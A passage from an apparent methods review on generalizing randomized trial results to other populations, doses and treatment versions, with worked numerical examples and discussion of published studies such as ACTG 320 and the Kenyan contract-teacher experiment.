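For a yes-or-no outcome, bounds of this kind on the effect of treatment are always 100 percentage points wide and always include zero, so an analyst can't show from records that a drug helps without adding an assumption.

One option is to assume a limit on how much the populations differ. A selection node allows a mechanism to differ by any amount, which is often more than anyone thinks plausible. Suppose we suspect that the invented drug works somewhat differently in the health service's population, but are confident that neither age-specific effect differs by more than 2 points. The 4.4-point estimate then becomes a range from 2.4 to 6.4 points. This is enough to conclude that the drug helps, even though the effect isn't formally transportable.

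In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) develop a much more general version of this idea. The theory of causal abstraction studies maps between causal models, usually a detailed model and a coarser one of the same system. A map is acceptable if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Felekis and colleagues instead map the study population's model to the target population's model, which has the same variables. Their map changes a variable only if its mechanism may differ between the populations.

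If an exact map exists, it carries over the results of all the interventions under consideration at once, whereas sID handles one effect at a time. If none exists, the method searches for the best approximate map and calculates how wrong it could be for any target within a stated distance of the study population. This gives an interval for the target effect, which the method can produce even when no transport formula exists or there are no data from the target population to evaluate one.

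In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the stated distance was large enough to cover the real difference between the populations. The weak point is that somebody has to choose this distance, and for a population nobody has studied, the choice is largely a matter of judgment. Some of the general intervals were too wide to be informative, though intervals that assumed the direction of the change were several times narrower. The practical algorithm also assumes linear equations with additive noise, which many medical outcomes don't satisfy.

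### What an assumption about mechanism adds

An assumption about how a treatment works can sometimes replace an interval with a single number. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment cuts the risk of an illness from 20% to 10%. In the target population the untreated risk is 4%, and nobody knows why it is lower. The selection node then points to the illness, so the effect is not transportable.

A doctor would probably still make a prediction by assuming that some measure of the effect is the same in both places. That measure could be the risk ratio, which is the treated risk divided by the untreated risk, or the risk difference, which is the treated risk minus the untreated risk. It could also be the odds ratio, which compares the odds of illness (the chance of getting ill divided by the chance of not getting ill), or the survival ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding the illness.

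| Measure assumed constant | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with treatment in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 2% |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 1.8% |
| Risk difference | −10 points | −6% (impossible) |
| Survival ratio | 1.125 | −8% (impossible) |

All four measures describe the trial correctly, and the trial can't show which of them will stay constant. Two make impossible predictions here, which rules them out, but choosing between the other two requires knowledge of the treatment.

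If the treatment prevents half of the cases that would otherwise occur, whatever the untreated risk, and never causes the illness, then the risk ratio is constant and the treated risk in the target population is 2%. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the treatment never causes the illness. The trial would have given the same result if the treatment had prevented every case but caused the illness in one in eight of the people who would otherwise have stayed well, since one eighth of 80% is 10%. In the target population, this would produce a risk of one eighth of 96%, or 12%, which is three times the untreated risk.

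Cinelli and Pearl prove a theorem that covers this situation. It assumes that the treatment protects the same share of people who would otherwise become cases in both populations, and harms the same share of everyone else. Under these assumptions, the numbers above put the target risk between 2% and 12%. If the treatment harms no one, the target risk is 2%.

They also show that a second trial can replace the no-harm assumption. In a population with an untreated risk of 10%, the treated risk would be 5% if the treatment never did harm and 11.25% in the extreme case. Two trials are generally enough to calculate both shares. The two trials can also expose a false assumption, because the calculation sometimes gives an impossible share, such as a negative one.

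### Choosing an effect measure

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that the choice of measure should follow from the mechanism. They revive the biostatistician Mindel Sheps's 1958 proposal to use the risk ratio for treatments that reduce a risk and the survival ratio for treatments that increase it. Penicillin, for example, prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose bacteria are susceptible to it. It removes a share of the cases that would have occurred, so the risk ratio stays constant if susceptible bacteria are equally common elsewhere. Penicillin also causes severe allergic reactions in people with certain predispositions. This adds cases among people who would otherwise have had no reaction, so the survival ratio is the natural choice. A constant risk ratio for allergic reactions would require something implausible, such as a gene that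 protects people from all allergies as long as they avoid penicillin.

The choice of which ratio to carry over can affect decisions. A nationwide Israeli study found that a COVID-19 vaccine was associated with 3.2 times the usual risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, applying that risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the study's survival ratio of 0.999973 predicts about 1.003%. A doctor who used the first figure might well advise against the vaccine.

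These recommendations depend on two strong assumptions: that the treatment works in only one direction, and that susceptibility to it is unrelated to the untreated risk. The second may fail if, for example, people prone to allergies in general are more likely to react to penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept this and suggest adjusting for signs of general susceptibility or calculating bounds. They also prove that if the treatment has an effect, adjusting for whatever determines who responds can make the odds ratio constant only if it makes every other measure constant too. No simple mechanism of this kind therefore supports the 1.8% in the table.

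Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) argue for the difference instead in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. For an outcome such as blood pressure, an analyst can write a patient's treated value as the untreated value plus an effect that depends on the patient. The analyst then has to adjust only for characteristics that change this effect, and can ignore those that change only the untreated value. Ratios generally require adjustment for both kinds.

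This argument is weaker for yes-or-no outcomes, as the −6% in the table shows, and Colnet and colleagues limit it to certain untreated risks. In their example, blood pressure treatment reduces the risk of stroke by 40% in patients with either mild or moderate initial risk, but the risk difference is 0.6 percentage points in the lower-risk group and 8 in the higher-risk group. For yes-or-no outcomes they also describe a model in which the risk ratio suits beneficial treatments and the survival ratio suits harmful ones, so their disagreement with Huitfeldt and colleagues is smaller than it first appears.

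### The dispute over selection diagrams

Huitfeldt's interest in effect measures led him to question selection diagrams. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) distinguish between assuming that two populations share the same size of effect on some scale and assuming that they share the same distribution of outcomes, both with and without treatment. Selection diagrams rely on the second assumption, which is much stronger because the analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, including causes unrelated to the treatment.

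Their example is a trial in men that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. To extend this result to women with a selection diagram, researchers would have to measure all the causes of heart disease that differ between the sexes, which they could not hope to do. In a blog post, *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), Huitfeldt complains that the approach "throws the baby out with the bathwater" because it considers what happens to treated people but ignores the comparison with untreated people, which is what doctors have traditionally carried over. He also argues that listing what determines the size of an effect is far easier than listing everything that causes the outcome.

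The homeopathy example is less damaging than it looks. Someone who believes that homeopathic remedies are inert can leave out the arrow from treatment to heart disease, which makes the effect zero in women too. That belief comes mainly from chemistry. The trial alone doesn't justify it, because an average effect of zero in men could combine benefits for some with harm to others, and the proportions could differ in women. Still, the broader complaint is fair, because most doctors given the figures of 20%, 10% and 4% would think 2% a sensible guess, and the simplest selection diagram doesn't yield any estimate.

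Cinelli and Pearl agree that the simplest diagram doesn't yield such results, but they think this is correct, because a selection node pointing to the outcome allows the populations to differ in any way. They propose adding the missing knowledge to the model, as they did for Russian roulette. A constant survival ratio then follows from the model, given that the game never saves anyone. They conclude that selection diagrams are "indispensable" for this kind of reasoning, partly because they show when the conclusion fails. For example, if poor health also affected a player's luck, the ratio would no longer have to be constant.

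The mathematical disagreement has mostly disappeared. Both sides rely on the same condition, that among people with the same outcome without treatment, the outcome with treatment doesn't depend on the population. Huitfeldt and colleagues derive this condition from a non-graphical model of the factors that make people respond, and their 2021 paper cites Cinelli and Pearl's bounds for cases in which a treatment can both help and harm. The remaining practical question is which representation makes it easier for a researcher to judge whether the condition holds, and neither side has tested this on researchers.

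Cinelli and Pearl tested the condition on real trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, about 1.1% of untreated children and 0.8% of treated children died during the trial. In West Java, 4.6% of untreated children died. The model, which assumes that the supplements never kill, predicted that 3.3% of treated children there would die, and 3.2% did. A constant risk difference would have predicted 4.3%. This is encouraging, but the model's 95% interval ran from 2.5% to 4.4%, which includes both predictions, so the trial was a weak test of which was better.

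Cinelli and Pearl warn against applying the vitamin A result where most child deaths have causes that the supplements don't prevent. Suppose the supplements prevent 30% of deaths from measles and diarrhea and no other deaths. Where those diseases cause 90% of deaths, the risk ratio for all deaths is 0.73, and where they cause 30%, it is 0.91. Huitfeldt and colleagues likewise don't extend their argument for using the risk ratio to deaths from all causes.

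## Extending a randomized trial to a target population

Researchers who extend real trials often state their assumptions as conditions on potential outcomes instead of drawing a selection diagram. They then apply an estimator, a procedure for calculating the target effect from data. They need each trial participant's characteristics, treatment and outcome, but only the characteristics of people in the target population.

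### Four assumptions

In this approach, X stands for the measured characteristics, A for the treatment and Y for the outcome. The letter S now labels people, with S = 1 for trial participants and S = 0 for the target population. The aim is to estimate E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 0], the average effect in the target population. The conditions that Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) list in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* amount to four assumptions:

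- The trial is valid. Participants with the same characteristics all had some chance of each treatment, P(A = a | X, S = 1) > 0, and the treatment they got was unrelated to how they would have fared on it, E[Y(a) | X, S = 1, A = a] = E[Y(a) | X, S = 1].
- People who are alike on the measured characteristics have the same average effect in both populations: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, S = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, S = 0].
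- The populations overlap. Every combination of characteristics that occurs in the target population had some chance of appearing in the trial: P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0.
- The treatment means the same thing in both places. Anyone who receives treatment a has the outcome Y(a), inside or outside the trial.

Randomization takes care of the validity of the trial, provided that participants take the treatment they were assigned and nobody drops out.

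The assumption of similar effects is the riskiest. Researchers can't test it with these data, which include no outcomes from the target population. An S-admissible set of characteristics satisfies it, but a researcher without a diagram has to use knowledge of the treatment to judge whether it holds. Dahabreh and colleagues make the stronger assumption that people who are alike on X have the same average outcome in both populations, both with and without the treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues criticize a similar assumption in selection diagrams.

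A treatment can be used differently in a trial and in the target population, even when the people are alike. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of home tests for COVID-19. Trial participants usually take these tests under supervision. Once the tests are on sale, nobody supervises the users, so false negatives become more likely. Adjusting for users' age or health would not correct for this.

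### Weighting the participants

One estimator gives more weight to participants who resemble the target population. A participant's weight is the odds that someone with the same characteristics belongs to the target rather than the trial:

w(x) = P(S = 0 | X = x) / P(S = 1 | X = x)

Suppose the invented drug's trial had 1,000 participants, 800 of them under 65, and the health service supplies the ages of 1,000 people it serves, 300 of them under 65. Each younger participant gets a weight of 300/800 = 0.375, and each older participant gets 700/200 = 3.5. The 800 younger participants then count as 300 people and the 200 older ones as 700, matching the target's age mix. A larger sample from the health service with the same age mix would multiply both weights by the same factor and leave the result unchanged.

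Suppose also that half of each age group received the drug, with these results:

| Age group | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.375 |
| Older | 32 of 100 (32%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3.5 |

The weighted recovery rate with the drug is (240 × 0.375 + 32 × 3.5) / (400 × 0.375 + 100 × 3.5) = 202/500, or 40.4%. Without the drug it is 180/500, or 36%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, which matches the result from the transport formula.

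This answer is less certain than the trial's own result because it depends so heavily on 200 people. A common way to measure the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as an unweighted one from 390 people. With the numbers in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the trial's estimate of 8.4 points runs from about 2 to 14, and the interval for the estimate of 4.4 points runs from about −5 to 14. The trial provides good evidence that the drug helps people like its participants, but not that it helps the health service's population on average.

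### When the trial left people out

Now suppose the trial had enrolled nobody over 65. The weight for older people would be 700/0, which is undefined, and there would be no participants to apply it to. A careless analyst might not notice, because all 1,000 participants would be young and get the same weight, and the software would still return an effect of 10 points. That estimate would be right only for the younger 30% of the health service's population.

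A model that includes age in years could hide the problem in another way. If the drug's effect were 12 points at age 50 and 8 points at age 60, a straight line through those figures would predict 4 points at age 70, no effect at 80 and harm at 90. These predictions would come from the choice of a straight line, since the trial has no data on anyone that old.

The health service could limit its question to people under 65, for whom the trial provides an estimate, or it could accept a range. The average effect in its population is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × e, where e is the unknown effect in older people. With no assumption about e, this could be from −67 to 73 points. If doctors are confident that the drug doesn't harm older people and doesn't help them more than it helps younger ones, the range shrinks to 3–10 points.

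A trial with very few older people is not much better than one with none. If 5 of 1,000 participants were older, each of those 5 would get a weight of 140, and the effective sample size would be about 10.

The trial and the target population need to overlap only on the characteristics that the analyst has to adjust for. Ling and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in people whose body mass index is above 35. If body mass index modifies the effect, researchers can't extend the result to people who are only at risk of obesity, because none of them have an index above 35. If it doesn't modify the effect, this lack of overlap isn't a problem.

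Unlike the similarity of effects, overlap can in principle be checked with the data, as Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022) note in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, but the check becomes difficult when there are many characteristics. Ling and colleagues advise researchers to include as many potential effect modifiers as possible, which makes the assumption of similar effects more believable. But ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, more than the number of participants in the invented trial, so some combinations must be missing from it. Researchers therefore rely on statistical models to estimate results for the missing combinations.

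### The ACTG 320 trial

*Generalizing evidence from randomized clinical trials to target populations* (Cole and Stuart, 2010) used such a model in an early application of weighting to a real trial, ACTG 320. The trial enrolled 1,156 American adults with HIV between January 1996 and January 1997. Its investigators randomly assigned 577 to a protease inhibitor plus two older drugs and 579 to the older drugs alone, and followed them for about a year. The rate of AIDS or death in the three-drug group was about half that in the two-drug group (hazard ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.33 to 0.77).

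The target population was the people in the United States infected with HIV in 2006, as estimated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Cole and Stuart used logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, to estimate how likely people of a given age, sex and race were to be in the trial, and calculated weights from these probabilities. The weighted hazard ratio was 0.57, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.00. The benefit was therefore somewhat smaller in the target population, and the interval was wider, reaching 1, the value for no effect.

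Because the weights covered only age, sex and race, the estimate is right only if people who match on those three did not differ between the trial and the target in anything else that modifies the effect, such as the stage of the disease. *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021), a later analysis of the same trial, compared its participants with a more closely matched group of patients. This group included only patients who had not yet received combination therapy and whose last count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was below 200 per cubic millimeter.

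Women also made up only about 20% of the trial's participants. Weighting can correct for this if the women in the trial resemble those outside it, but eligibility rules may have kept many women out. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites research finding that trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of a cohort of women with HIV. If the reasons for exclusion modify the effect, weighting the remaining women cannot make them represent those who were excluded.

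### Outcome models and the doubly robust combination

Instead of modeling who joins the trial, researchers can model who recovers. They fit a model to the trial data that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics, usually with a separate model for each treatment. They then predict the outcome of every person in the target sample, once with the treatment and once without it. Finally they average each set of predictions and subtract. In symbols, the average outcome under treatment a is

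E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ]

For the invented drug, the model predicts that 60% of the 300 younger people and 32% of the 700 older ones would recover with the drug, an average of 40.4%. The predictions without it average 36%, so the effect is again 4.4 points. The two methods give the same answer here because age has only two categories and neither model needs assumptions to fill gaps in the data. With many characteristics they can disagree, because weighting depends on a correct model of who joins the trial, while the outcome approach depends on a correct model of who recovers.

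A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. It averages the outcome model's predictions over the target population, then corrects that average by adding the weighted average of the model's prediction errors for the trial participants.

Suppose an analyst builds an outcome model that ignores age. It predicts the trial's overall recovery rates for everyone, 54.4% with the drug and 46% without it, which gives an effect of 8.4 points. But among treated participants, the prediction is 5.6 points too low for younger people and 22.4 points too high for older ones. Weighted to the target's age mix, the average correction is 0.3 × 5.6 − 0.7 × 22.4 = −14 points, which lowers 54.4% to 40.4%. The same calculation lowers the untreated figure by 10 points to 36%, so the corrected effect is 4.4 points.

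Now suppose the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong. The prediction errors then average zero within each age group, so weighting the groups incorrectly doesn't bias the estimate. If both models are wrong, the estimate can be biased. An unmeasured effect modifier can also bias it, even when both models describe the measured characteristics perfectly.

*Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) compares the estimators in simulations. The outcome model gave the most precise estimates, the doubly robust estimators were nearly as precise, and weighting was much less precise. All were approximately unbiased, but every model in the simulations was correctly specified, so the results don't show how the estimators perform when a model is wrong.

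The same paper uses the methods to estimate how surgery would affect all 2,099 eligible patients in a heart surgery study, of whom 780 agreed to randomization and 1,319 declined. All the estimators gave a ten-year risk of death of about 18% with surgery and 20% with medical therapy alone. Their agreement suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but it is not evidence that the patients who declined would have responded as the participants did, because every estimator assumes this.

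### Checks against a randomized comparison in the target population

The most direct check is to extend a result to a population that has also had a trial, and compare the two results. Dahabreh and colleagues (2019) did this with two centers of HALT-C, a trial of the drug peginterferon in patients with chronic hepatitis C. They used data from 94 patients at one center to predict how treatment would change platelet counts at the other, then compared the predictions with the randomized results from 92 patients there.

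At the first center, treatment lowered the platelet count by about 36 units, after adjustment for differences between the treated and untreated patients. The estimates extended to the second center ranged from 50 to 65 units, and that center's adjusted result was 62. The methods therefore moved the estimate toward the second center's result. But the interval around that result ran from 39 to 85, so it was compatible with all the extended estimates. The researchers had also picked these two centers because their results differed, so some of the difference may have been due to chance, which adjustment for patients' characteristics can't be expected to reproduce.

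Melody Huang ran a similar check on a job-training program in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022). Evaluators had randomly assigned access to the program among applicants at 16 sites. Among 636 women in Omaha, access raised earnings by about $1,110. Huang weighted the Omaha women to resemble the 5,466 women at the other 15 sites, which increased the estimate to $1,360. The experimental result at those sites was $1,250.

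Huang concludes that the weighted estimate had little bias. It was close, at $110 too high, but the unweighted estimate was $140 too low. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only $30, which is weak evidence that the adjustment itself helped.

In both checks, the trial and the target came from the same study, so the treatment and procedures were much the same. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) show in *Comparing randomized trials* that two separate trials can disagree even when the usual assumptions for extending a result hold. Taking part in a trial may affect people's health through extra monitoring, counseling or other care. If nurses telephoned everyone in the invented drug's trial, the 4.4 points would be the drug's effect in people who also receive such calls.

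Chiu and Dahabreh describe three situations in which the answers should still agree. They should agree when participation has no effect of its own, when it has the same effect in both trials, or when its effects differ between the trials but it changes the outcome by the same amount with and without the treatment. For example, if the calls raised everyone's recovery rate by 3 points, the difference between the groups would stay the same. If the calls mainly reminded people to take the drug, they would help only the treated group, and a second trial without calls would find a smaller effect. So a disagreement between an extended estimate and a second trial doesn't prove that the researchers missed an effect modifier.

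### Sensitivity to an unmeasured effect modifier

Most target populations have no trial to check against, so researchers ask how wrong the assumption of similar effects would have to be to change their conclusion. The earlier range of 2.4 to 6.4 points came from the simplest version of this sensitivity analysis, which allowed each age-specific effect to differ by up to 2 points. The 2019 method of Dahabreh and colleagues generalizes this by subtracting a chosen amount from the predicted outcome under each treatment and repeating the calculation for many choices. For yes-or-no outcomes, subtraction could produce impossible probabilities, so their 2022 method changes the odds of the outcome instead.

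These methods don't require anyone to name the missing variable, but it can be hard to say what size of error is plausible. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) split the error into two more familiar quantities in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*:

bias = moderation strength × moderator imbalance

The strength is how much the treatment effect changes with the missing variable. The imbalance is how much that variable's average differs between the target population and the trial, among people with the same measured characteristics.

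For the invented drug, the missing variable might be frailty. Suppose the drug's effect is 6 points smaller in frail people, and the proportion of frail people at each age is 20 percentage points higher in the health service's population than in the trial. The average effect in that population is then 4.4 − 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 points. The average benefit would disappear if the product of these two differences reached 4.4 points, for example if the drug's effect were 11 points smaller in frail people and the imbalance were 40 percentage points. A doctor can reasonably argue about whether either figure is plausible.

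If the trial recorded frailty but the health service did not, researchers can use the trial to estimate how strongly frailty modifies the treatment effect. They then have to guess only how common frailty is in the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* provides methods for this case.

The units of a missing variable are not always as clear as they are for frailty, so Asiaee and colleagues also express strength and imbalance as proportions between 0 and 1. Strength is the share of the variation in the treatment effect that the missing variable explains after accounting for the measured characteristics. Imbalance is the share it explains of the variation in who is in the trial, after the same adjustment. The robustness value is the product of these two proportions needed to change the conclusion, so a larger value means the conclusion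 is harder to overturn.

To judge whether the robustness value is large, researchers can pretend that a measured variable is missing and calculate its product. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, a missing variable would need a product of 0.04 to reverse the sign of the effect, which is twice the product of age (0.02), the strongest measured modifier.

Huang's method, which is designed for weighted estimates, has three parameters. It compares the weights the researcher used with the ideal weights, which would also take account of the missing variable. The first parameter, R², is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that is due to the error in the actual ones. The second, ρ, is the correlation between that error and the size of the treatment effect for each person. The third, σ², is how much the effect varies from person to person. The bias is then

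ρ × √( var(w) × σ² × R² / (1 − R²) )

The bias is zero if the error in the weights is unrelated to the treatment effect, or if the effect is the same for everyone. Nobody can observe σ² directly, but the trial data put an upper limit on it. Huang suggests using a cautious value near that limit while varying the other two parameters.

Huang reports a robustness value of 0.41 for the job-training estimate of $1,360. This means that the true effect would be zero if the error in the weights explained 41% of the variation in the ideal weights and 41% of the variation in the treatment effect. The robustness value is on a different scale from the product that Asiaee and colleagues use.

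Huang also compares this with the measured characteristics. Leaving out a variable as strong as age would make the estimate about $480 too high, so a missing variable would have to be nearly three times as strong as age to account for the whole $1,360. Motivation, which the program's evaluators suspected was important, might be such a variable. The weights already include education and previous earnings, which probably capture part of it, so only the remaining difference would cause bias.

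Benchmarks like these are useful only if the measured variables include some important ones. If researchers recorded only weak effect modifiers, a missing variable could easily be several times stronger than any of them. A high robustness value doesn't mean that the estimate is accurate. In Huang's example, if a missing variable were as strong as age, the program's effect would still be positive but about a third smaller, which could matter to a government deciding whether the program is worth its cost.

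Both methods require assumptions. The simple product formula of Asiaee and colleagues relies on a linear model of how the missing variable changes the outcome, and their robustness value also requires the imbalance to be the same for everyone. In their simulations, the range of possible bias never contained the true effect when they set the limit on moderation strength too low, and always did once the limit was high enough. Researchers also have to add sampling error to this range. For the invented drug, sampling error matters more than frailty, because the interval around the 4.4 points included zero even before accounting for a missing variable.

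## Other doses and other settings

Reweighting changes how much each participant counts, but it can't show how any participant would have fared on a dose nobody received or in a place where the study didn't run.

### A dose nobody received

Suppose researchers test a new drug in people who match the target population in every respect. Compared with no drug, 10 mg raises the recovery rate by 4 percentage points and 20 mg raises it by 6. A clinic wants to know what 40 mg would do.

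Reweighting can't estimate the effect of 40 mg. The two populations overlap perfectly and every participant already has the same weight, so there is nothing to correct. The method also requires that participants had some chance of receiving each treatment, but nobody could have received 40 mg, so there are no outcomes at that dose to average. The transport formulas don't help either, because they take the term P(y | do(x)) from the trial, which supplies it only for the doses it tested.

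The clinic therefore has to draw a curve through the results and extend it. Here are two curves that fit the trial exactly, where d is the dose in milligrams:

| Dose | Trial result | 12d / (20 + d) | 0.5d − 0.01d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 mg | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 mg | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 mg | not tested | 7.2 | 6 |
| 40 mg | not tested | 8 | 4 |
| 60 mg | not tested | 9 | −6 |

On the first curve, the benefit keeps rising but levels off. On the second, it peaks at 25 mg and then falls, so 40 mg is no better than 10 mg and 60 mg does harm.

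Infinitely many other curves fit the data equally well. The expression c × d × (d − 10) × (d − 20) is zero at all three tested doses for any value of c, so adding it to either curve preserves the perfect fit. It also changes the prediction at 40 mg by 24,000c, so a suitable c can produce any prediction at that dose. A larger trial of the same doses would measure the 4 and the 6 more precisely, but it still wouldn't determine the response at 40 mg.

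### What could decide between the curves

Knowing how the drug works could help in choosing between the curves. Pharmacologists expect a curve like 12d / (20 + d) when a drug works by binding to a limited number of receptors. As the receptors fill up, each extra milligram does less, and the benefit approaches a ceiling, here 12 points. The other curve describes a benefit that grows in proportion to the dose, minus a harm that grows with the square of the dose. Laboratory evidence that the drug damages the liver at high doses would favor a curve of that general shape, though hardly that exact formula. In *Field Experiments, Theory, and External Validity*, Wilke and Humphreys (2019) use a simulated bargaining problem to show how theory in social science can similarly support claims about other treatments as well as other populations.

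Testing another dose is more direct, but the choice of dose matters. At 15 mg the curves give 5.1 and 5.3 points, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect. If about half of patients recover without the drug, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 27,000 patients per group to distinguish the curves at 30 mg, and about 2,500 at 40 mg. Of these doses, 40 mg would be the most informative, but its safety is also the least certain.

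A third possibility is to assume something about the curve's shape without choosing a formula. If doctors assume that a higher dose never does less good, the benefit at 40 mg is at least 6 points, which rules out the second curve. They might also assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra milligram adds no more than the one before. Between 10 and 20 mg the benefit grew by 0.2 points per milligram, so at 40 mg it could be at most 6 + 20 × 0.2 = 10 points. Together, the two assumptions give a range of 6 to 10 points. Diminishing returns alone would not have ruled out either curve, because both have it. The first assumption can fail, as it did for dexamethasone in some COVID-19 patients.

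Predicting the effect of a dose between two tested ones is much safer than predicting the effect of a dose outside their range. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, does the former for a program run by the company Opower, which mails households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbors'. Two sites randomly assigned households to monthly or quarterly reports. Each additional report per month saved a further 0.52% of electricity use. Allcott used this slope to adjust the results of other sites to a common frequency of 0.58 reports per month, which lies between quarterly and monthly. The adjustment was small, and a straight line is probably good enough over that range. The same line would predict that weekly reports save 1.7 percentage points more than monthly ones, roughly doubling the program's effect. Nothing in the data supports that prediction,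 and households might stop opening reports that arrive so often.

Similarly, a one-year trial can't show whether a benefit fades in the third year or a harm builds up. The effect may also change after a program ends. In *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2012) ask how long the effect of the same energy reports lasts after the reports stop, and whether it lasts longer in households that received them for longer.

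Toxicity needs its own dose curve. Even if the benefit followed the first curve to 8 points at 40 mg, a side effect too rare to notice at 20 mg could become common at the higher dose. Knowing the benefit at 40 mg is therefore not enough to justify prescribing it.

### Versions of a treatment

Patients recorded as receiving the same treatment may receive different versions of it. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery, whose result may depend on the surgeon. They write a patient's outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, in this case the surgeon. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, analysts can ignore the versions. This may be true for only some outcomes. The choice of surgeon might, for instance, affect the risk of infection but not survival ten years later.

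If the versions do matter, a trial estimates the average effect across the ones it included. Suppose an operation raises survival by 12 points when an experienced surgeon performs it and by 2 points when a less experienced one does. If experienced surgeons performed 80% of the operations in a trial, the trial would find a benefit of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points. In a region where they perform only 30%, the benefit would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 points. The arithmetic is the same as for age, but the weights are the shares of operations performed by each group of surgeons. Reweighting the trial's patients to match the region's patients would leave the estimate at 10 points.

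People sometimes need an average over versions. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon should care about the average result, and that a health system can't have its most competent surgeon perform every operation. But the patient and the health system both need the average over the surgeons available to them, who may differ from those in the trial.

The problem is worse for treatments with vague definitions. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (Hernán and VanderWeele, 2011) discusses "prevention of obesity", which could mean exercise, a change of diet or many other things. The effect of such a treatment depends on the mix of versions in the population, and when nobody knows the mix, the effect elsewhere can be unpredictable. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives a more ordinary example, starting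 breastfeeding. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also give their babies other food.

An exposure can also be compound because of how researchers define it. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* counts people as exposed if they have at least three of five metabolic abnormalities, and 16 combinations meet that definition. According to the study, its estimate will not carry over unchanged to a population with a different mix of combinations.

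In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl argues that such effects are well defined even when the means of intervening are imperfect, because the definition of a causal effect doesn't depend on those means. This may be right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help a city that wants to reduce obesity. The city has to choose a particular means, such as exercise, which may affect health in ways unrelated to weight.

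Pearl and Bareinboim treat the problem of versions as a special case of transportability. The version comes between the treatment and the outcome, as the marker did in the earlier example, and a selection node points to it because the two places use different mixes of versions. The marker formula then gives the 5 points for surgery. To use it, the analyst must know which version each patient received, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the version and the outcome. For example, if the sickest patients go to the best surgeons, the trial will make those surgeons look less skilled than they are.

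The formula also doesn't cover versions of a treatment that the trial left out. A trial of a tablet doesn't show what an injection of the same drug would do, unless pharmacologists know how much of the drug reaches the blood by each route and have reason to think that no other difference matters. Without that knowledge, the injection presents the same problem as the 40 mg dose.

### Who delivers the program

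Treatments with the same written description can differ in practice, as an experiment in Kenya showed. Contract teachers are extra teachers whom schools hire on short-term contracts, at well below civil-service pay. Earlier trials in several countries had found that they improve learning at low cost, and in 2009 the Kenyan government announced a plan to fund them. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the plan's pilot.

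They sampled 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. They randomly assigned 64 to a contract teacher managed by the local branch of World Vision, an international charity, 64 to one managed by the government, and 64 to no contract teacher. The contracts and timing were the same under both managers. The teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in mathematics and English in October 2011.

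In the World Vision schools, a contract teacher raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, or from the 50th to the 57th percentile for an average pupil. In the government schools, the effect was significantly smaller and indistinguishable from zero. Because the experiment randomized who managed the teachers, the gap is unlikely to reflect differences between the schools. An analyst with only the World Vision results could have reweighted them perfectly to match Kenya's pupils and still have badly overestimated the effect of a government program.

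Bold and colleagues are more tentative about the reasons. The two managers were about equally successful at filling the jobs (88% of government schools and 86% of World Vision schools employed a contract teacher at some point). But in October 2010, during the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. The government-managed teachers in the experiment may then have stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their salaries, and schools with longer delays saw smaller gains.

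Pupils in the government schools happened to have somewhat higher scores before the program began. The estimate of zero for those schools is therefore less certain than it looks, because it depends on whether analysts adjust for this difference. Bold and colleagues argue that they should, because the difference arose by chance.

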